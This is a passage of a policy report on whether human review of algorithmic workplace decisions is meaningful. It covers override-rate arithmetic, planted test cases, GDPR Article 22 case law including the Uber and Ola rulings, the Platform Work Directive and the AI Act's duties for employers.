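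In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. He argued that the policies can then make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty system seem acceptable. Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before adopting it. The survey covered governments rather than private employers, but a company that points to its managers' signatures is making the same kind of promise.

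### When review helps

Human review sometimes improves decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, an AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women than the AI's, and they became fairer as the recruiters deliberated more.

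This seems to conflict with the Washington experiment, but the tasks were different. The recruiters who searched by themselves had to form an opinion about the candidates. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the AI's choices next to the résumés and had about a minute for each qualified candidate. People would plausibly correct a system more often if they had formed their own view first. The two studies do not prove this, since they differ in many other ways, and one measured gender bias while the other measured racial bias. The recruitment study also measured the fairness of the lists, which does not show whether they contained the right people.

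Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI when the task was easy, and in which explanations of the AI's advice helped more when the task was hard. But explanations do not always help, and their effect often depends on the type of explanation.

A firm could apply this at little expense. It could ask the manager to review a picker's record and write down a provisional view before she sees the software's recommendation. It could also ask her to cite evidence other than the score, which is roughly what California's new rule on corroboration will require in some cases. Neither step would help much if she has only two minutes per worker.

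### Tests an outsider could apply

In this report, meaningful human review means review by a person who has the information, time, competence and power to change the outcome. A labour inspector, a union or a researcher could test for most of these conditions without knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

An inspector could start with the reviewer's power to overrule the system, because without it the other tests are pointless. The Conversation describes a worker named Diallo, who lost his job because a previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Automated systems then carried out the dismissal, and his managers could not explain or overrule it. An inspector can ask whether the reviewer can stop a dismissal alone, whether anyone has done so in the past year, and what happened to that person afterwards. By contrast with Diallo's managers, Amazon's managers could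 stop a warning, and the staff at Andon Labs could have refused the dismissal.

An inspector should also check what the reviewer sees. If the screen shows only a score and a recommendation, the reviewer can confirm that the score is below the threshold but can't tell whether it is right. Useful information includes the worker's own explanation, equipment faults, approved leave and the direct supervisor's opinion. Amazon does fairly well here, at least on paper, since its managers asked workers why they had been away from their stations. The reviewer must have had such information when making the decision, so information added to the file after the worker complains doesn't count.

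Time is easier to measure. Most software records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. Suppose managers spent 50 hours on 1,000 recommended dismissals, an average of three minutes each. That is enough time to read a score and a short attendance record, but not to talk to the worker. The average can mislead, because managers might approve 950 obvious cases in one minute each and spend about 40 minutes on each of the other 50, for about the same total. An inspector should therefore ask for the time spent on each case. A long time is weaker evidence of a careful review than a short time is of a hasty one, because a case can stay open while the manager is at lunch.

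The override rate is the figure companies can produce most easily, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Still, a rate of zero over thousands of cases is a strong reason to investigate, and so is a large gap between two managers who receive similar cases.

### What a 1% override rate can hide

Suppose a warehouse company's software recommends 1,000 dismissals in a year, and 80 of them are wrong by the company's own rules. Those 80 include pickers who had broken scanners and pickers who were on approved leave. Reviewers overturn ten of the 1,000 recommendations.

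The reviewers caught at most 10 of the 80 errors, or 12.5%, and only if all ten recommendations they overturned were wrong. If five of the ten were sound and a manager overturned them out of sympathy, the reviewers caught 5 errors, or about 6%. Either way, at least 70 people lost their jobs by mistake after a human had approved the decision.

Now suppose a second company also has 1,000 recommendations and ten overrides, but its software made only ten errors, and its reviewers caught them all. Both companies report an override rate of 1%.

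In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers overturn, and f the share of correct ones that they overturn by mistake, then

override rate = p·c + (1 − p)·f

The company knows the left side, but the three quantities on the right are unknown, and many combinations of them give the same result. A high override rate does not prove good review either, because managers also raise it when they overturn sound recommendations at random or to protect their friends.

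Investigators could learn more by reinvestigating a random sample of files from the beginning. A hundred files from the first company would contain about eight errors. If reviewers were catching most of these errors, the override rate would be well above 1%. A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate, and the investigators must not know what the original reviewers decided, or they may defer to them too.

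A direct way to test reviewers is to plant cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong among the real ones. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. In the warehouse, a planted case might be a picker whose score fell because his scanner was broken for two weeks, with the repair record in the file. The picker should be invented, so that nobody loses a job if the reviewer misses the error.

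Suppose each company adds 50 such cases. Reviewers at the first company overturn 6 of them, or 12%, and reviewers at the second overturn 45, or 90%. Allowing for chance, the true rates are probably between 6% and 24% at the first and between 79% and 96% at the second, so even 50 cases are enough to distinguish the two companies clearly. The test also gives a rough estimate of the software's error rate. If reviewers seldom overturn a correct recommendation, the error rate is about the override rate divided by the share of errors they catch. That is 1% divided by 0.12, or about 8%, at the first company, and about 1% at the second. At three minutes per case, the 50 extra cases would take each company's reviewers two and a half hours a year.

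The calculation assumes that real errors are about as easy to notice as planted ones. A company that wants a good result could plant absurd mistakes, such as a dismissal for someone who left a year ago, so an outsider should choose the cases or at least inspect them. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know when the test is taking place. Telling them that tests happen throughout the year avoids this, and it is a further benefit if this makes them more careful all year.

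Planted errors also test only for mistakes that a careful reader could find in the file. They would not show whether the threshold is too strict or items per hour is a bad measure of a picker's work. They would also miss the bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where no single recommendation was wrong. A tester could detect that bias by sending reviewers the same file twice under different names, with the same recommendation, and comparing how often they approve each version.

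## What does the GDPR entitle a worker to know?

Only someone with access to a company's files can run these tests. A dismissed worker usually has only the dismissal letter. In the European Union, the main law that lets workers ask for more information is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle data about people. Its rules on automated decisions cover employers, banks and phone companies, but the two leading rulings on those rules from the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, concern a loan and a phone contract. Lawyers therefore have to work out by analogy what the rulings mean for a dismissal.

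### When software may decide alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract, and the GDPR's preamble gives fully automated recruitment as an example of a significant effect. It is less clear whether decisions about shifts and individual tasks meet either test.

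For years, lawyers disagreed about whether a firm could let software make such decisions until somebody objected. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the Court of Justice settled this in 2023 by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a firm needs an exception before it automates the decision. This matters at work because workers can't object to automated decisions they don't know about.

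A firm may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer can seldom rely on consent, because regulators doubt that people who fear for their jobs can refuse freely. Regulators also read "necessary" strictly in the contract exception. The warehouse could have a manager decide whom to dismiss, so automating the dismissals would not be necessary.

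An employer that qualifies under the contract or consent exception must still, at a minimum, let the worker give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter rules apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or union membership.

### What the employer has to reveal

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the duties to inform workers, which three other articles state in the same terms. The employer must disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of that decision-making. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the employer collects data from the worker, Article 14(2)(g) when the data comes from somewhere else, such as a background-check company, and Article 15(1)(h) when the worker asks.

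| What the picker might want | Where the right comes from | Does it depend on the decision being solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the data about him, including his scores | Article 15 | No |
| A warning that software will make decisions about him | Articles 13 and 14 | Yes |
| The logic of the system and its consequences | Articles 13, 14 and 15 | Yes, on the narrower reading |
| An explanation of his own dismissal | Article 15 | Yes, on the narrower reading |
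| A human who will reconsider an automated dismissal | Article 22(3) | Yes |

Articles 13 and 14 require a pre-use notice, which is usually a few lines in a privacy policy that the picker received when he started. The GDPR does not require the employer to tell him, when it dismisses him, that software was involved, so he has to think to ask. He also has no right to learn how often managers override the system, because that information is about the firm and not about him.

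The GDPR does not make clear whether these rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The articles require an employer to reveal automated decision-making of the kind covered by Article 22 and to explain its logic "at least in those cases". Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the Dutch cases described below, argues that this phrase could also cover decisions in which a human took part. The Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information about such a decision in 2020. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the phrase narrowly in 2023, and Mike reports that national courts still disagree.

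### The employer judges first

On the narrow reading, almost everything the picker could learn about the system depends on whether the decision was solely automated, and his employer is the first to judge that. Because the manager signed the letter, the company will probably conclude that she made the decision. It then has no reason to send a notice, explain the score or offer a review. If the picker asks, he receives his own data and a statement that the company does not make solely automated decisions.

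That answer may be wrong. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. To check or challenge the answer, the picker would need to know how long the manager spent on his file and how often she disagrees with the software, but only the company has those records.

The rule also gives employers an incentive to add a hurried signature to each dismissal, since this may let them escape the duties to explain, although the outcome is the same for the worker. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the prohibition. If Eurofound is right that most systems now assist managers, most algorithmic management appears to escape it.

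### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose the weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

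The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had not decided, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

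In effect, the court looked for real rather than formal authority. The bank had the right to decide, but the score usually determined the outcome.

The ruling fits the picker's dismissal best if an outside company scores workers for its own purposes and sells the scores to the warehouse. It fits less well if the warehouse runs the software itself, because the employer then both holds the score and signs the dismissal letter, leaving no third party and no gap of the kind that worried the judges. A court might prefer to ask only whether the manager's review was meaningful. Mike reads the ruling and the national cases more broadly, so that an intermediate output can count as a decision whenever it materially affects what happens next.

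With the hypothetical figures from the first section, both approaches would probably help the picker. Managers signed 412 of 415 recommended dismissals, or 99.3%, which seems close to "almost all cases". But the court set no percentage, and a manager who investigated every case and agreed 412 times would be relying on her own enquiries rather than the score. If managers rejected a third of the recommendations, a court's decision would be hard to predict.

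Mike also proposes a way to separate trivial automated decisions from serious ones. A driver who is not offered one ride has lost little, but being flagged or downgraded affects what work the driver is offered from then on. On this view, the choice of the picker's next aisle would fall outside Article 22, while a place on the dismissal list could fall within it. Mike would also assess a series of automated steps as a whole. In the warehouse, one bad week has no consequence, but three in a row put a worker on the list. This is a scholar's proposal and not settled law, but it suits algorithmic management better than judging each output separately.

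### What an explanation must contain

The other leading ruling is about what an explanation must contain. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated poor creditworthiness. CK complained to the data protection authority, and the case eventually reached the Court of Justice.

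In February 2025 the court ruled that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

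Scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitles people to the reasons for a particular decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it required only general information about how a system works. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, takes the 2025 ruling to mean that people do have a right to an explanation of a specific automated decision. The court reasoned that people need to understand a decision to use their right under Article 22 to contest it.

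Suppose the picker's dismissal counts as solely automated, and the warehouse's threshold is 80 items per hour. His averages for the three weeks were 74, 76 and 77. In the middle week he picked 86 items per hour on three days, but only 61 on the other two, when his scanner was broken, so his average was (3 × 86 + 2 × 61) / 5 = 76. Without those two days, his average for that week would have been 86, and he would not have been on the list. He would have a strong argument if the company's explanation included this, but not if the company told him only that it "uses productivity and attendance data".

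A Swedish case shows that regulators sometimes expect this much even in a general notice. Mike describes how the Swedish authority fined Klarna, a bank, in 2022 partly because its privacy notice only listed types of data, such as contact and financial information, without telling customers which circumstances always led to a refusal. The equivalent for the warehouse would be to tell pickers in advance that three weeks below 80 items per hour put them on the dismissal list.

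Firms often object that such details are trade secrets. Under the 2025 ruling, an employer can't refuse an explanation just by calling the system secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the worker's. The warehouse would struggle to argue that items per hour is a trade secret. A vendor whose model combines hundreds of measurements would have a better case, and the worker might then receive only part of the explanation.

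In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory because it excludes in-depth technical information and the procedure for weighing secrets is burdensome. The lack of technical information matters less to the picker, who mainly needs to know about the broken scanner, than to a union that suspects bias and would want to test the model on many workers. But even the picker's explanation comes from his employer, and he has little means of checking it.

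The procedure can also be too slow. An employer normally has one month to answer a request under Article 15, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. In Germany, a worker generally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court. A German picker who asks for an explanation on the day he is dismissed may have to sue before he receives it.

### Ola, Uber and the first Dutch rulings

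Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, have tested these rights more thoroughly than any other workers. Most of them drove in Britain but sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. A British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), and the organisation Worker Info Exchange supported them.

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains three cases that the Amsterdam District Court decided in March 2021. In two of them, drivers asked Uber and Ola for their own data and for the logic of the software, partly to prove that they were employees. They mostly failed to get the logic. The court was not persuaded that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers significantly affected the drivers, and it reached the same view of Ola's ride allocation, earnings profiles and detection of irregularities.

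Ola's automatic penalties were different. Its system deducted money from a driver's pay if it judged a ride invalid. The court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria and the part each played in the decision. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

The remaining case was about Uber drivers who lost their accounts for alleged fraud. The effect on the drivers was obvious, so the argument was about whether the decisions were "solely" automated. Uber said its software only raised a signal, and its risk team then investigated. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The drivers did not contest this description, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats an uncontested statement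 as proven. The court therefore found that humans had made the decisions, and the drivers received no explanation.

In a fourth ruling from the same year, which often causes confusion, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). That was a default judgment, meaning Uber had not defended the case, so it is weak evidence of how the court would have decided a contested case over human review. The ruling dates from 24 February, according to Zwenneblog (2022), although the news reached Britain only in April.

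### The appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three contested cases again, and this time the drivers won most of what they wanted.

| System | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching of drivers and passengers | No significant effect shown | A significant automated decision that Uber must explain |
| Ola's ride allocation, earnings profiles and fraud detection | No significant effect shown | Ola wrongly refused the drivers' requests |
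| Uber's closure of accounts for suspected fraud | Humans decided | Solely automated for three of the four drivers |

Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, also lists pricing and driver ratings among the processes that the appeal court treated as automated decisions, so the category extends well beyond dismissal. A single ride is worth little, but the software that allocates and prices every ride determines most of a driver's income.

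BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the closure of the drivers' accounts in the most detail. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and two members of the risk team then had to examine other facts and circumstances before confirming it. But Uber did not explain to the court how these team members had influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them respond.

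The reviewers worked in Kraków, and TaxiPoint reports that the court found their qualifications unclear. Uber also gave no examples or figures of cases where a conversation with a driver had affected the outcome. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court accepted that a human had probably been involved. The interview distinguished his case from those of the other three drivers, on whom Uber had used similar software.

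The two courts reached different results without really disagreeing about what counts as human review. The drivers lost in 2021 because they had not challenged Uber's description of its review. In 2023 the Dutch appeal court ruled against Uber because the company could not support that description with evidence. The later ruling is encouraging for workers, who can seldom prove what happened in an office in another country. If other courts also expect employers to show that their review was real, employers will need good records of it. However, the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the Netherlands, and it depended on how little Uber told the court.

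According to Metikoš, the court also ruled that the companies had to tell drivers which factors went into a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that such concerns might justify withholding some details but not everything. The Court of Justice took a similar position two years later.

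Some summaries of the appeal are wrong. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports the finding that the review was symbolic, but its account of the ruling says that every case involved meaningful human intervention. The District Court reached that conclusion, and the appeal overturned it. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the reversal explicitly, and BDK Advokati, which has no such connection, agrees.

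The sources also disagree about two of the case numbers. WageIndicator assigns ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 to the dispute about ride matching and 796 to the one about closed accounts. Metikoš appears to reverse them, placing both the one unsuccessful driver and the order about factors and weights in 793, although those details match the case about closed accounts. Both sources number the Ola judgment 804.

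### €584,000 for saying too little

The drivers won their appeal but did not get the explanation. Uber then sent two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal, more information about its human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber disclosed nothing useful about the profiling or the factors behind the software's decision.

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied and owed the two drivers €584,000, or 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The judge refused to cap the penalty and thought Uber might be withholding information to protect its business model. ADCU was a party to the dispute, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports the October ruling.

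Uber argued again in these proceedings that humans had made the decisions, an argument that would have removed its duty to explain them. By then the drivers had spent most of three years in the dispute over "solely". Few dismissed workers could pursue such a case without a union, and most would have found other work long before it ended.

### From two drivers to a €825 million fine

Regulators have the power to demand records, which lets them do things a single worker can't. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers and covers events from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

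The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud and had blocked others with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. It concluded that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that received the complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore does not address the harder question from the Amsterdam appeal of how much a human reviewer has to do.

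Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final decision. The company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That number excludes temporary suspensions, during which drivers also lost their income.

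Another case could extend Article 22 to everyday management. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a Dutch class-action writ, alleges that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break the prohibition. The claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. The consultancy Oxera estimated for the claimants that 48% of drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour because of the system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In a British sample, 66.7% earned less, losing an average of £5,337. These estimates are preliminary, and no court has tested them.

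Oxera worked from records of real rides that drivers had obtained through access requests. Workers have a right to a copy of their data whether or not decisions are "solely" automated, so they can use it even if their employer insists that humans make every decision. Researchers can learn little about an algorithm from one driver's file, but with a large collection they can see who earns less and when. A warehouse union could likewise collect pickers' scores and compare those of workers who were dismissed with those of workers who stayed, without waiting for the company to explain its decisions.

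### Is a right to a human decision worth having?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor who studies algorithmic management, has doubts about a general right to a human decision. In 2023, Adams-Prassl and several colleagues published a blueprint for regulation that would ban fully automated dismissals. For algorithmic management in general, the blueprint gives at least as much attention to review after a decision, consultation before a firm introduces a system, and assessments of the system's effects.

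Such doubts are reasonable, since human managers can also be biased and can't always explain their own choices. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than by a right to a human one. The experiments on biased hiring advice in the previous section give further reason for doubt, since a person who follows the software adds little to the decision. Under the GDPR, that person's sign-off may even leave the worker with less information, because it can take the decision outside Article 22.

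Defenders of the right to a human decision can reply that software can consider only the data it receives, whereas a manager who talks to the picker may learn that his scanner was broken. Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch authority, argued more simply when announcing the Uber fine that a computer should not make decisions with such major consequences on its own. Courts can also require evidence of a real review, as the Amsterdam appeal court did, so that a signature alone does not satisfy the right.

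The two sides are closer on dismissals than they first appear, since Adams-Prassl and colleagues would also prevent software from dismissing anyone on its own. They disagree mainly about whether the law should centre on human involvement. For disclosure, it probably should not, because a worker needs an explanation whenever software strongly influenced the outcome, whether or not a person signed off on it. Metikoš favours the Austrian reading of Article 15 for this reason, and the AI Act's separate right to an explanation also covers some decisions that humans make with AI.

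### Proposed changes in Brussels

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new Article 22 would list the conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a firm could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

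This would remove the main objection to automating the picker's dismissal under the contract exception, which is that a manager could have made the decision. The warehouse would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and to offer human intervention afterwards. The change could also improve disclosure, because an employer that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a human made it.

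Another part of the proposal, which could matter more to workers, would let firms refuse or charge for access requests if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Uber and Ola drivers wanted their data partly to prove they were employees, and Oxera used such data to estimate lost pay. Employers could argue that requests like these have little to do with data protection.

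The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before any of this becomes law. Sterling's report in August 2026 still described the existing ban as the current rule, so they do not appear to have agreed yet. Until they adopt the change, workers have the rights in the present text, as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, on automated decisions, with new rules that took effect in February 2026. For most solely automated decisions, a British employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions and can rely on other legal grounds, such as its legitimate interests, provided it offers safeguards. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

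The safeguards require a firm to give people information about significant automated decisions it has made about them, and to let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The duty to inform may be better for workers than the EU rule, because a British employer has to provide the information without waiting for a request. A picker dismissed by software alone should therefore hear about it in Britain, but might have to ask in the EU.

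But the British rules still apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In judging whether involvement was meaningful, the Act requires firms to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. A productivity score is a form of profiling, so a manager merely confirming the score would be weak evidence of a human decision. But the employer is still the first to judge whether the involvement was meaningful, and in both Britain and the EU, a picker whose letter carries a manager's signature may hear nothing about the software.

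## What do newer European laws add?

Two EU laws from 2024, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act, cover software even when it only helps a person decide, so a manager's signature matters less under them than under the GDPR. The directive applies only to work through apps. The AI Act also covers ordinary employers, but only if their software counts as AI. As of December 2026, few workers can use either law yet, because most EU countries have missed the directive's deadline and the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for employers.

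### What platforms must disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on people who work through a platform. A delivery company must therefore make the same disclosures whether its software suspends couriers by itself or staff approve every suspension from a list the software has drawn up. Platforms must also disclose systems that only monitor or evaluate people, so the duties begin at the first step of the scale of delegation, where software only supplies data. The duties cover self-employed couriers as well as employees.

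The platform must explain in writing what kinds of decisions its systems make or support, the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance, and its grounds for closing accounts or refusing to pay. It must also explain what its monitoring systems record, why, and who receives the data. Some people receive more of this information than others.

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
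| Applicants | A short notice about the systems used to select them | Before the selection starts |
| People working through the platform | A short notice about the systems that directly affect them, and a full one if they ask | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full information on all relevant systems | Before the platform uses them, before such changes, and on request |
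| National authorities | Full information on all relevant systems | On request |

People also have rights over individual decisions. A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that a system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If the decision restricts or closes the courier's account, withholds pay or has a similarly serious effect, the platform must send written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the courier hasn't asked for them. If the courier then asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The GDPR usually allows a month for replies to access requests.

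The written reasons are close to a post-use notice, but the directive doesn't expressly require the platform to mention the software in them. A courier told in a letter that the reason was "repeated late deliveries" would have to check the platform's general notice to learn whether software supports such decisions. Some self-employed people have no right to these reasons or to a review, because they count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

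### The decisions a human must take

Only a human may restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the person as much. Unlike the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Platforms may still let software set pay, offer jobs and rate people, as long as they explain it.

The directive doesn't define how much the human has to do. A reviewer who approves each suspension in ten seconds might satisfy the wording, as rubber-stamping might under the GDPR. But a platform gains much less from rubber-stamping under the directive, because it must give the courier written reasons whether or not the review was real.

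The directive does more to protect the people who oversee the systems. They must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions have affected people. It must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them information on the results. The directive does not mention override rates, but this evaluation would be an obvious place to ask for them.

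Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information. The maximum fine, as under the GDPR, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten others had finished consulting or published a plan.

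The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, so Lithuania may have finished very late or the paper's source may have missed it. The paper found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had already admitted that the country would be late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had recently urged the government to present a bill. Luxembourg has had a bill since February, according to Eurofound's *Platform Work Directive*.

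Some of the late countries already had laws on platform work. According to the law firm Littler, Spain has presumed since 2021, and Belgium since 2023, that platform workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise. The directive requires a similar presumption. But a courier can be an employee and still know nothing about the software that assigns deliveries.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their own country has passed a law. A courier in Berlin cannot yet use it to demand written reasons. The European Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. For now, the Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers'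 status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken the protections workers already have, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

### What the AI Act will require of employers

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate their performance, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Three of the Act's provisions would help a worker find out about such a system.

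Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 26(11) requires whoever uses a high-risk system to inform the people about whom the system makes or helps make decisions. This includes job applicants, who do not yet work for the employer. Neither provision requires the employer to describe how the system works or to tell people afterwards that it influenced a particular decision.

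Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal should qualify, since it has legal effects and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects workers against unjustified dismissal. The picker could therefore ask his employer what part the software played, even though a manager signed the letter. But he would have to know to ask, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give him the same right.

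These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus, which also includes the proposed changes to the GDPR. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the employer's duties, but it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so workers probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. Under the Act's transitional rule, systems already in use when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives employers a reason to install new software early.

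### "Solely", "support" and "AI"

The three laws would treat the picker's dismissal differently, although the facts are the same each time.

| Law | What triggers the duty to inform or explain | Does it cover the picker, whose manager signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A decision based "solely" on automated processing, on the narrower reading | Only if the manager's review was not meaningful |
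| Platform Work Directive | A system that takes or supports decisions | No, because he does not work through a platform |
| AI Act | A high-risk AI system that makes decisions or helps to make them | Only if the software counts as AI |

The picker's software may well not count as AI under the AI Act, which defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. People at the warehouse or its vendor wrote the rules that put him on the list, so he could be left with only the GDPR. If the warehouse had bought a model that predicts which pickers will perform badly, the AI Act would apply. This is an odd place to draw the line, because an employer can dismiss people just as effectively with a crude rule as with an advanced model.

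The Act limits an employer's ability to argue that its AI is too minor to be high-risk. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but never a system that profiles people, such as one that scores workers' productivity.

For workers, "take or support" is the best of the three triggers. The employer can't avoid it by having a manager sign off on the decision, and nobody has to find out how long the manager spent on the file. But it covers so many systems that workers could receive more notices than they can use.

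### What a representative can see

A union or works council (an elected body that represents a firm's staff) can compare many decisions and spot patterns that a worker who sees only one would miss. Suppose the warehouse dismisses 40 pickers in a year for low scores, and 24 of them used an older scanner model that only a fifth of the pickers carry. If the scanner made no difference, about 8 of the 40 would have had one. Each of the 24 knows only that his own scanner was slow, and may assume he was unlucky. Someone with the whole list could quickly see that the warehouse may be dismissing people because of its own faulty equipment.

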